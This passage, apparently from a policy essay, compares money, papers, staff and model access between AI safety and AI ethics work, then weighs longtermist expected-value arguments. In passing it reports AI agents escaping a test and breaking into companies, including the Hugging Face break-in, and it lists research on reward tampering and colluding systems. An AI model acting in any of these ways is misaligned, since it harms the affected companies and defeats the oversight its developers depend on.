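| UKRI | 2023 | £31 million | Announced | Responsible AI research |

The largest figures in the table are also the least certain. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for paying anything out. Some of the employees' shares will go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit but don't require them to pass the money to a charity in any given year.

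### What to count, and on which side

Much of this money supports neither agenda. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets, which may help cure diseases but won't make AI fairer or easier to control. The foundation also gave 163 community non-profits $50 million to explore how AI can help people get services, sustain the arts and support local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Recipients may choose not to use AI at all. A housing charity could spend its grant on a chatbot or on finding out why a landlord's software rejects its clients.

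The OpenAI Foundation says on its website that it is "built to address both", meaning AI's potential to solve hard problems and the challenges that advanced AI will bring. Safety researchers give their critics a similar-sounding reply, but about present harms and catastrophic risks. Counting the foundation's whole budget toward either side of that dispute would be a mistake, and headlines can encourage it. Fortune's headline for Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, mentions only job losses, although jobs are one of four areas that will share the money.

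Work on job losses is hard to classify. Some workers have already lost their jobs to AI, which is a present harm, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes its $200 million partly as preparation for future instability. Counting that money under present harms is reasonable, because few people would call unemployment a catastrophe on the scale of mass death.

Security spending makes the largest difference to the totals. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help American providers of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Criminals already use AI to break into computers, so the programme addresses a present harm. It would also help defend the power grid against an attack by a far more capable AI agent. The commitment covers AI tools,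 training and technical help, so its cash value may be well below $1 billion.

The totals below show how much these choices matter. They include one fifth of Humanity AI's five-year pledge, and count OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments as if the companies spent them in a single year.

| What the total includes | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Share for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI | $490 million | $100 million | 83% |
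| The same, plus company money for work on jobs and child safety | $490 million | $302 million | 62% |
| All of the above, plus cyberdefence counted as catastrophic risk | $1,490 million | $302 million | 83% |
| All of the above, but with cyberdefence counted as present harms | $490 million | $1,302 million | 27% |

The first two totals are both defensible. The first covers independent grants, and the second adds Anthropic's work on jobs and the $2 million OpenAI committed, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, to research on how AI affects children. Adding both government institutes to the first total would raise the share for catastrophic risk to about 85 percent, even though the British institute also works on fraud and child sexual abuse.

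Other spending doesn't appear in any database of AI grants. Universities pay the salaries of many academics who study fairness, and nobody adds these up. If 500 of these academics cost $200,000 each a year, counting them would double the present-harms figure in the first total and cut the share for catastrophic risk to 71 percent.

Including companies' trust-and-safety teams, which remove abusive material and investigate misuse, could change the comparison much more. Facebook said in 2021 that it was on track to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. Counting even a tenth of that as work on AI's present harms would put the two sides roughly level. But most of those employees dealt with what people posted, and many would have had the same job without chatbots.

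Grant totals also omit lawsuits. When eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI, taxpayers, not foundations, pay for work that benefits people harmed by chatbots. The lawsuit also deals with rogue agents, so any division of the lawyers' time between the two problems would be a guess.

Some of the safety side's money is hidden too. Anthropic says it does most of its public-benefit work inside the company, including research on AI safety and interpretability. This research also has commercial value, because a model that behaves predictably is easier to sell. Outsiders can't tell how much of the research budget goes to preventing a catastrophe and how much goes to improving the product.

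The narrow total is the best test of the critics' complaint because it measures money available to people outside the companies. A moderator at Facebook may protect many users, but can't publish an investigation of Facebook. An independent group such as Gebru's can investigate any company as long as it can pay its staff.

### The critics' case about Anthropic's wealth

Some critics expect the imbalance to grow. The philosopher Émile Torres once moved in the same circles as researchers on existential risk and is now one of their harshest opponents. Two months before Anthropic's share sale, Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism (EA). Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

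Torres's evidence against effective altruism is mostly about the movement's past conduct. One example is Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who followed the movement's advice to get rich in order to give more away, and is now serving a 25-year prison sentence. Torres also notes that an umbrella organisation for the movement bought a historic house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. These cases are a good reason to ask how the movement would spend a fortune, but they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's employees will give it one.

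The ties between Anthropic and effective altruism are better evidence. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Dario Amodei was involved from 2008 with GiveWell, a charity evaluator associated with the movement. His sister and co-founder, Daniela, married one of GiveWell's founders. Both Amodeis have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label, but Shultz cites reports that some Anthropic employees plan to give part of their money to the movement's organisations.

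If employees followed Coefficient's pattern, the effect would be large. Suppose they and the company gave away 5 percent of their $70 billion each year, and 58 percent of that went to long-term and existential risk. The total would be

$70 billion × 0.05 × 0.58 ≈ $2 billion a year,

or about four times what Coefficient gave to that category in 2025. Humanity AI's $100 million a year would then look tiny.

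But Anthropic's donors may not follow that pattern. Supporters of effective altruism also care about malaria and extreme poverty. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July. One founder of Anthropic plans to give to a government savings scheme for children. The only example Anthropic gives of how it might use its Public Benefit Fund is helping workers displaced by AI. The company has separately promised $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

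Torres is therefore probably right that the share sale will bring effective altruism a great deal of money, but would be wrong to claim that most of Anthropic's charitable money must go to the movement. Some of the money the movement receives will pay for mosquito nets.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) makes a different objection, arguing that effective altruists are entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI systems take over from people. Unlike Torres, who fears that people preoccupied with catastrophe will have too much money, Williams fears that people whose money is tied to the industry won't do enough to prevent one. A safety researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence could fully agree with Williams.

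Moskovitz and Tuna are an obvious example of such ties, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This addresses the suspicion of greed but not the whole conflict of interest. If the non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, so anyone who hopes to spend that money on good causes has some reason to dislike a law that would halt the company's research.

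The tie doesn't prove that Coefficient's grants favour Anthropic. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to do this, though Anthropic might support the safeguards it finds easiest to meet.

Jacobin adds that research meant to make AI safe has often made it more capable. Its examples include training models with human feedback, which helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. If that is right, some of the $490 million helps companies build better products and addresses neither present harms nor catastrophic risks. Less money would then be going to preventing catastrophe than the grant descriptions suggest, which weakens the complaint that catastrophic risk gets too much.

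The magazine goes too far when it cites Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion as evidence that few problems in history have been less neglected than AI safety. Investors value Anthropic that highly because they expect it to sell a lot of AI. A safety researcher could reply that a rich developer makes the problem more urgent without paying for an independent check on its models.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, the writer Faine Greenwood (2026) makes the complaint about allocation with a joke about a country that ignores the real dangers of drones and spends "almost all of our money" on the risk that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The narrow total comes fairly close to "almost all", but the joke works only if readers find catastrophic AI risk absurd. That is harder to assume than it was in 2023, now that OpenAI's agents have escaped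 a test and broken into another company.

### Other funders, joint projects and the money for building AI

Defenders of the current split reply that work on present harms has its own funders. Humanity AI is one example, and several large foundations supported such work before it existed. In November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but didn't say over how many years. The MacArthur Foundation, which backs Humanity AI, has also said in *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) that it will give more, though the increase covers all its causes, from climate to human rights.

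These funders exist, but many grants to AI ethics groups are small. Between 2021 and 2023, Ford and MacArthur awarded Gebru's institute $3.1 million in three grants, each lasting two or three years. Ford's largest award to the Algorithmic Justice League in those years was $1.33 million over three years. Torres is founding an institute to oppose the ideologies behind the race to superintelligence, and was still asking readers for funding in November 2026 (Torres, 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*). One new critic's lack of a backer doesn't prove that donors are biased, but pointing to other funders is less reassuring to someone who has to raise next year's salaries.

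Some projects have support from both sides. The Pro-Human AI Coalition includes more than 50 organisations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work and develop its own AI systems. This work could serve both concerns, but the list of members doesn't show how much money each concern will receive.

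Journalism is a less obvious case. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Safety money would be funding work on a present harm if, for example, a reporter on one of these grants exposed a biased hiring tool. But if most of the stories are about superintelligence, critics will see the $10 million as a way to buy attention for one agenda.

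Defenders also say that both communities are small compared with the companies they are trying to restrain. Anthropic's share sale alone raised $81.3 billion, nearly 140 times the $590 million in the narrow total. A donor worried about either danger might do more good by persuading Anthropic to spend another 1 percent of that sum on testing than by taking a grant away from the other community.

This is a strong argument for alliances against the companies. It doesn't answer the complaint about how to divide what donors give, because money that others fail to spend on testing isn't available to pay an ethics group's staff. Williams's concern also becomes more serious if the companies' wealth is the main obstacle for both communities, because one of them may soon depend on that wealth.

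### Unequal money and diverted money

Spending on catastrophic risks diverts money from work on present harms only if that work would otherwise have received it, so the split in funding can be very unequal without any diversion.

Two $10 million grants for research on AI takeover can look identical in a database even if only one took money from work on AI's present harms. One donor might have cancelled a programme on algorithmic discrimination to pay for the grant, while the other was choosing between AI takeover and malaria and never considered funding work on discrimination.

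Coefficient seems more like the second donor. Its other main causes are global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement itself, so if its AI safety spending displaced other grants, malaria charities are more likely to have lost money than AI ethics groups. Jacobin also compares these causes, setting $490 million for long-term risks against $150 million for global health. Nothing in these figures suggests that Coefficient cut a large fairness programme to pay for AI safety. Much of Anthropic's charitable wealth is also new, so it has no earlier recipients who could lose funding.

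Diversion is easier to imagine in government. Peter Kyle defended the British institute's decision to leave out bias by pointing to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge. When that competition opened in 2023, it offered about £400,000, less than 1 percent of what the institute now receives in a year. The same ministers control both budgets, so money for one could have gone to the other. But there is no sign that they cut the competition's funding to pay for the institute. They created both in the same year and gave the institute much more money.

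Diversion could also happen more slowly, in a way that would not show up in grant records. An engineer who joins Anthropic worried about surveillance may spend five years among colleagues worried about extinction and then give her shares to their cause. Researchers could look for this by asking employees now which causes they favour and comparing the answers with their gifts in a few years. But employees might have changed their minds because they heard good arguments rather than because they followed the crowd, and the comparison would not show which.

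If no money was diverted, the distraction argument is much weaker as an account of where the money came from. The rejoinder still holds, though a defender could say that spillover makes up for the imbalance. If each dollar spent on catastrophic risk also did 20 cents' worth of good for people facing present harms, Coefficient's $490 million would do $98 million worth of such good, about as much as Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. But grants for testing whether models can design pathogens probably do far less, so the defender would have to show which grants make up the difference.

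A funder who found that hard to show could change the split at fairly low cost. If Coefficient moved a tenth of its spending on long-term and existential risk to present harms, it would still have about $441 million for long-term and existential risk. The $49 million it moved would equal almost half of Humanity AI's annual budget.

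## Who does the work and who gets access

A foundation that moved $49 million to work on present harms would still need people to hire and systems for them to study. Critics say the AI safety community also has more researchers, better-placed allies in government and closer ties to AI companies. The claim about researchers is the easiest to check, because researchers publish papers.

### How much each side publishes

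Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 12 academic conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only their safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers.

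That result is evidence against any simple claim that one side has all the researchers, but it depends heavily on definitions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Among the papers in this larger collection that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27 percent met the narrower definition. Many of the others were about making ordinary systems more reliable.

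| Count | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Mixed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 | Not a category |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020 only | 34 | 318 | Not a category |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 only | 1,282 | 1,213 | Not a category |

By the narrower definition, ethics researchers published nearly twice as many papers over the six years, but safety researchers overtook them in 2025. Roytburg and Miller missed part of the rise in safety papers because they had no 2025 papers from two of the largest machine learning conferences. The critics therefore have a better case about the direction of the field than about its total output. But ethics research's share of all accepted papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, so there is little sign that safety research displaced it.

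Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters covered interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling AI systems that might resist their makers. Much of the rest could also help with present harms if researchers applied it to them.

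Safety papers seldom seem to discuss harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro found that 11 percent mentioned such harm in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The gap is partly a result of the definitions, because the model that classified the papers was instructed to class most work on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer a check that doesn't depend on those labels. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

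Several of the other papers found that toxic-language filters, or training meant to make models behave better, harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Both communities have a reason to study this problem, because a measure meant to make AI safer is causing a present harm. But the researchers who found the problem presented it as a matter of ethics, and safety researchers may never have come across it.

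Silva and Oduro explain the pattern through the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he represented all humanity. In their view, whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts fit this explanation, but they could also reflect the papers' subject matter. Someone who studies a model's internal workings may not mention any group of people, and 37 percent of the safety papers described no harm at all.

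### How far the two groups work together

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, in a network of 4,564 authors who had each published at least two of the papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors on the same side. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

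The separation is real, but the 83 percent figure exaggerates it. Specialists in any field usually write with each other, so we would need to compare another pair of neighbouring fields to know whether 83 percent is unusual. Just over half of the authors in the network had also used keywords from both fields in their papers. That probably overstates how many people work in both, since one stray keyword was enough to count.

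Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorship links separate researchers. Within five links, they could connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when they randomly shuffled the labels on the same network. So the two groups are somewhat harder to connect than chance would predict, but not cut off from each other.

Their most striking claim, that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, is poor evidence of a special rift between safety and ethics. Their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific people hold the network together, and they would do so however it was divided. A funder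 who wanted more joint work should still value these people.

In the latest version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the topics of 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The ethics papers come from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers include work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The two groups are almost equal in size because of how the researchers built the collection, so their sizes are not evidence of how large each field is.

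| Studied by both | Mostly studied in ethics | Mostly studied in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Systems whose reasoning people can't follow | Decisions that people can't appeal | AI that improves itself |
| Flawed or leaked test questions | Software that manages workers | Several AI systems colluding |
| Missing information about training data | Data collected without consent | AI that tampers with its own reward |
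| Weak governance | Unequal environmental damage | Models whose written reasoning is misleading |

The shared problems are close to those that defenders of "address both" usually name, which is good evidence for part of their reply. But researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers might study a model's unexplained decision so that a rejected applicant can challenge it, while safety researchers might study the same model to monitor or control it. A better explanation of how the model works internally might meet the safety researchers' needs but be useless to the applicant.

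Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4 percent of all the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute. That is unfair to the many authors whose silence isn't a refusal. Someone who has found a better way to measure bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss the loss of control over AI.

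Open hostility was rare, and most of it came from the ethics side. The researchers classed 1.5 percent of ethics papers as radical confrontation, compared with 0.3 percent of safety papers, which fits what Häggström found in conversation. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to mention the other field's concerns without engaging with them. They were also more likely to combine the two fields in earnest, though only 2 percent did.

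In the March 2026 version of the study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reported that safety papers had been becoming more similar to ethics papers. AI writing tools may explain part of the change by making all abstracts sound more alike. The measure also can't show whether safety researchers had changed their priorities or only their vocabulary.

Both studies have other limits. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, company reports and preprints, where much safety research appears, and counted only formal co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had one person label the risks in each paper, mostly without an independent check. They then used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. The model's scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own until the researchers read its explanations and revised some of their scores.

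### Staff in institutes, companies and legislatures

Academic papers leave out many of the people who work on AI risks. In 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar work. This rough estimate includes some staff at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which critics would place on the present-harms side. It also misses university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. Counting the AI ethics community would be harder, because many of its members are lecturers, journalists or civil rights lawyers who also do other work.

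People in AI safety tend to think they have too few colleagues. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the field's bottleneck. It reports that the MATS training programme has supported several hundred researchers since 2021 and describes that number as small for the size of the problem. Critics can accept this and still ask how many programmes of similar size train people to investigate welfare software.

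The imbalance is clearest in government. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. In an August 2026 job advertisement, it called itself the world's largest and best-funded team devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. Its senior staff have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, but none of the governments at Bletchley founded a comparable one for discrimination.

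Peter Kyle had told Parliament that the institute's new name would not change its work. But at the end of 2025 the institute said it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" and that the new name reflected this. This gives some support to critics who thought the new name mattered.

Companies have cut teams working on present harms and teams working on catastrophic risks. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Some of its members moved to other teams. If companies had been moving staff from present harms to catastrophic risks, OpenAI would probably have kept that team. These two cases look more like a conflict between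 precaution and products than one between the two communities.

Fellowships give donors more direct influence. In October 2023, Politico reported that what is now Coefficient Giving was funding a programme that paid for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. An adviser in a congressional office answers to the legislator and may spend most of the week on deepfakes. But a busy senator who knows little about AI may rely on the adviser's briefings, and a donor who pays the adviser can affect what those briefings cover without giving instructions.

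The fellows had evidently not won over Congress by the summer of 2026, when only about 20 members took artificial general intelligence seriously. They could still influence the details of a bill more than one would expect from that number, because few other people there would have read the technical parts. Foundations concerned with present harms could pay for advisers too, so the remedy need not involve reducing the number of fellows.

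### Who may test unreleased models

Governments and a few private groups can examine some of the most advanced models before public release. The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 leading models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), though not all were tested before release. METR also gets early access to some models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had for 10 days.

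The safety side has a good explanation for this arrangement. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to find out before a million people have the model, and before anyone can download a copy the company can't recall. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, October 2026) went further, saying that risks were now emerging "during AI development itself". The Hugging Face break-in is an example, since an unreleased research model did most of it. By contrast, an auditor can usually measure a hiring tool's bias from a year of real decisions, and an employer can stop using the tool if the results are bad.

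That argument is about timing, though, and doesn't settle what testers should look for once they have access. Silva and Oduro argue that developers, government institutes and research non-profits now decide which risks people measure. Most companies' safety frameworks require action when a model crosses a threshold for weapons, hacking or loss of control. Few have a threshold for a model that works much worse for Black users. Cohere is an exception, as is Nvidia, which lists unlawful discrimination "at scale". Researchers then build tests for the thresholds that exist, and those tests shape what funders will pay for and what journals will publish.

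The institute could look for some present harms with little extra work. For instance, it could give an unreleased model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, ask it to rate them, and compare the scores. Software could do most of this. Testers could adapt Inspect, the free evaluation software that the institute already publishes and that other countries' institutes also use. The result would be useful if thousands of employers were about to build hiring tools on that model. But Kyle told the institute not to focus on bias, and its staff have limited time with each model.

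Early access is also less secure than critics might assume. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. The British testers regained access after 17 days.

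An institute in that position has some reason to avoid tests that would annoy the companies, and many of its experts used to work for them. This doesn't prove it has been lenient. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Few people outside the industry would have known how to look for them. Still, a law that compelled access would let testers choose more freely which harms to test for.

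### Data on systems already in use

Many present harms don't show up until people use a system. In 2019, researchers found that an algorithm used across American hospitals referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers had treated a patient's likely medical costs as a measure of need, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The researchers could show this only because they had patients' medical records as well as the algorithm's scores.

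Access of that kind is rare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies were particularly secretive about how people use their models and with what effects. Researchers can pose as a lonely teenager and question a chatbot, but that won't show them whether real teenagers become more dependent on it over six months. Silva and Oduro's figures indicate how little research uses real-world evidence.

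| Evidence or method | Share of safety papers | Share of ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements of a model | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Even in AI ethics, fewer than one paper in twenty drew on a system in real use. Lack of access probably explains some of this, but running a model through a set of test questions is also quicker and cheaper than following people for six months.

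Companies have a legitimate reason to be more careful with usage data than with unreleased models. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical problems, affairs and confessions, and the people who wrote them didn't agree to let researchers read them. Testing an unreleased model doesn't raise this problem. Researchers could reduce the risk to privacy by working in secure research rooms or using chat histories donated by volunteers, though volunteers may differ from other users.

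Companies also have a less admirable reason to favor opening their models to safety testers over opening their records to people who study present harms, even if their executives care equally about both kinds of harm. When they let government experts attack an unreleased model, they get skilled advice and can fix the faults before launch. If they handed over records showing that a product had harmed its users, they could be giving evidence to the families now suing them.

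## How expected-value reasoning can undo a commitment to both

Governments and companies have practical reasons for sharing access unevenly, and a funder can have a philosophical reason for dividing its money unevenly. It may believe that present harms and catastrophic risks both matter, but work out how much good a dollar does against each and conclude that almost all its money should go to catastrophic risks.

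Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $5,000 has an expected value of $50. If the outcome at stake is the survival of everyone who might ever live, even a tiny chance of securing it can have a higher expected value than any good a funder could do for certain today.

### The argument from a vast future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagined people settling the roughly 10^13 stars in our part of the universe, with 10 billion people around each. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still thought reducing the risk of extinction mattered more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses very little of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is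 10 million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, should follow a simple rule: "Minimize existential risk!"

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, applied similar reasoning to charitable giving. Strong longtermism is the view that our actions today matter most for their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. Their benchmark for helping people sooner was malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

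They then estimated what $100 could do for AI safety. They assumed a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion therefore reduces the risk by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying this by the number of future lives, and dividing by the ten million $100 donations in $1 billion, gives the results below.

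| Expected future lives | What the estimate assumes | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | People stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 10^18 | A minute chance of settling the solar system | 1 million | 40 million times |
| 10^24 | Some chance of wider settlement or of conscious digital minds | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |

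Greaves and MacAskill consider their figure for AI risk very conservative, but they admit that no hard quantitative evidence shows what the spending would achieve. This lack of evidence matters most in the first row, which assumes 10^14 future lives. On that assumption, their other two examples, tracking asteroids and preventing pandemics, do slightly or much worse than bednets. Only AI safety still does better, and its evidence is the weakest of the three.

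Masrani, in *against longtermism* (2020), objects that people can use this reasoning to cut off funding for any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers." He has a point, because a different guess about space settlement changes the result far more than anything a funder could learn about its grants. But the objection doesn't show that the future has little value, and leaving it out of the calculation is also a guess about that value.

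Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this arithmetic could make extinction more likely. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. The larger estimates of future lives allow for this reasoning because they include conscious digital minds.

### How the budget divides

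Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks a dollar spent on catastrophic risk does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on present harms, a smaller ratio than any in the table. If returns are constant, meaning that the last dollar does as much good as the first, the funder should spend all $100 million on catastrophic risk. It should do the same even if the advantage were only 1 percent, because every dollar moved to present harms would do slightly less good.

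Returns usually diminish, though, as a field becomes more crowded. A common way to represent this is with logarithms, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If *C* is spending on catastrophic risk and *P* is spending on present harms, the funder wants the largest possible value of

1,000 × ln(*C*) + ln(*P*), where *C* + *P* = $100 million.

At the best split, the next dollar does equal good on either side. If *C* is spent on catastrophic risk and *P* on present harms, the next dollar is worth 1,000/*C* on the first and 1/*P* on the second, so *C* must be 1,000 times *P*. Present harms then get 0.1 percent of the budget, or about $100,000, which might pay an academic for six months.

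Returns could also diminish faster than this. The table shows the share for present harms under different assumptions.

| How returns behave | Present harms' share if catastrophic risk has a weight of 10 | Share if it has a weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic: doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar | 9% | 0.1% |
| Steeper: doubling the spending quarters the value of the next dollar | 24% | 3% |

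Diminishing returns ensure that present harms get some share, but with a weight of 1,000 that share is very small. A defender of "both" who accepts such a weight can't avoid this result by pointing out that AI safety is becoming crowded.

The case weakens somewhat as more money goes to long-term risks. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard argument concerns the value of spending a little more on a few risks now, and they ask how much of society's resources it could apply to. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, spent nearly $490 million on long-term risks in 2025.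 Even if all of that had gone to AI, the lowest advantage in the first table would fall only from 4,000 to about 250, assuming logarithmic returns.

Actual giving is much less lopsided than this theory recommends. With logarithmic returns, a single donor who weighted catastrophic risk about five times as heavily as present harms would choose the 83 to 17 split between Coefficient and Humanity AI. But that split comes from separate funders who each care mainly about one side, and a strong longtermist who controlled all the money would presumably change it.

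### Spillover, limits on value and long odds

Defenders of "address both" often argue that work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. But if preventing catastrophe gets 1,000 times the weight of reducing present harms, and returns are constant, a grant for present harms would have to be at least 99.9 percent as good at preventing catastrophe as a grant designed for that purpose, which few audits of hiring software could be.

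Spillover in the other direction can lead a funder to help with both problems while funding work on only one. Suppose returns are logarithmic and each dollar spent on catastrophic risk also does 20 cents' worth of good against present harms. If the funder spends its whole $100 million on catastrophic risk, present harms already receive $20 million worth of benefit. Another dollar for present harms is then worth so little that the funder should spend nothing on them directly, instead of the $100,000 it would spend without spillover. People harmed by AI would be much better off, but an organisation such as Gebru's would lose its grant.

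Another way out is to limit how much the future can count. Suppose a funder treats no catastrophe as worse than 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 for AI safety would then be worth 0.08 lives, about three times as much as $100 for bednets. With logarithmic returns, present causes would get 24 percent of the money. But the funder would have to explain why possible lives beyond the limit don't matter. The limit also decides the result, because a limit of 8 billion would put bednets ahead.

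The future may also be smaller than longtermists suppose. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, then after surviving this one it can expect only about nine more. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 90 billion lives, not 100 trillion. So if the danger is high and permanent, escaping it once is worth far less. A longtermist can answer that the danger will fall sharply if people get through the next century or so, perhaps because they will have learned to control AI. Much of the case for a vast future depends on that optimistic assumption.

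A funder could also refuse to stake everything on a tiny probability. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

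They reply that refusing such gambles also has strange consequences. One can build a series of gambles in which each offers a slightly lower chance of a much better prize than the one before. Someone who prefers the certain thousand to the long shot at the end must at some point refuse to move to the next gamble, and at that point no prize, however large, would make up for a very small drop in probability.

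They also argue that the probabilities aren't especially small for a whole society. People wear helmets when they cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, while $1 billion for AI safety might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting disaster. An individual donor's chance is far smaller. If $10 billion reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 gift would reduce it by one in 100 billion. Distrust of tiny probabilities therefore justifies a small donor's gift to an AI ethics group better than it justifies a government's decision to ignore catastrophe.

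### Dividing the money before comparing

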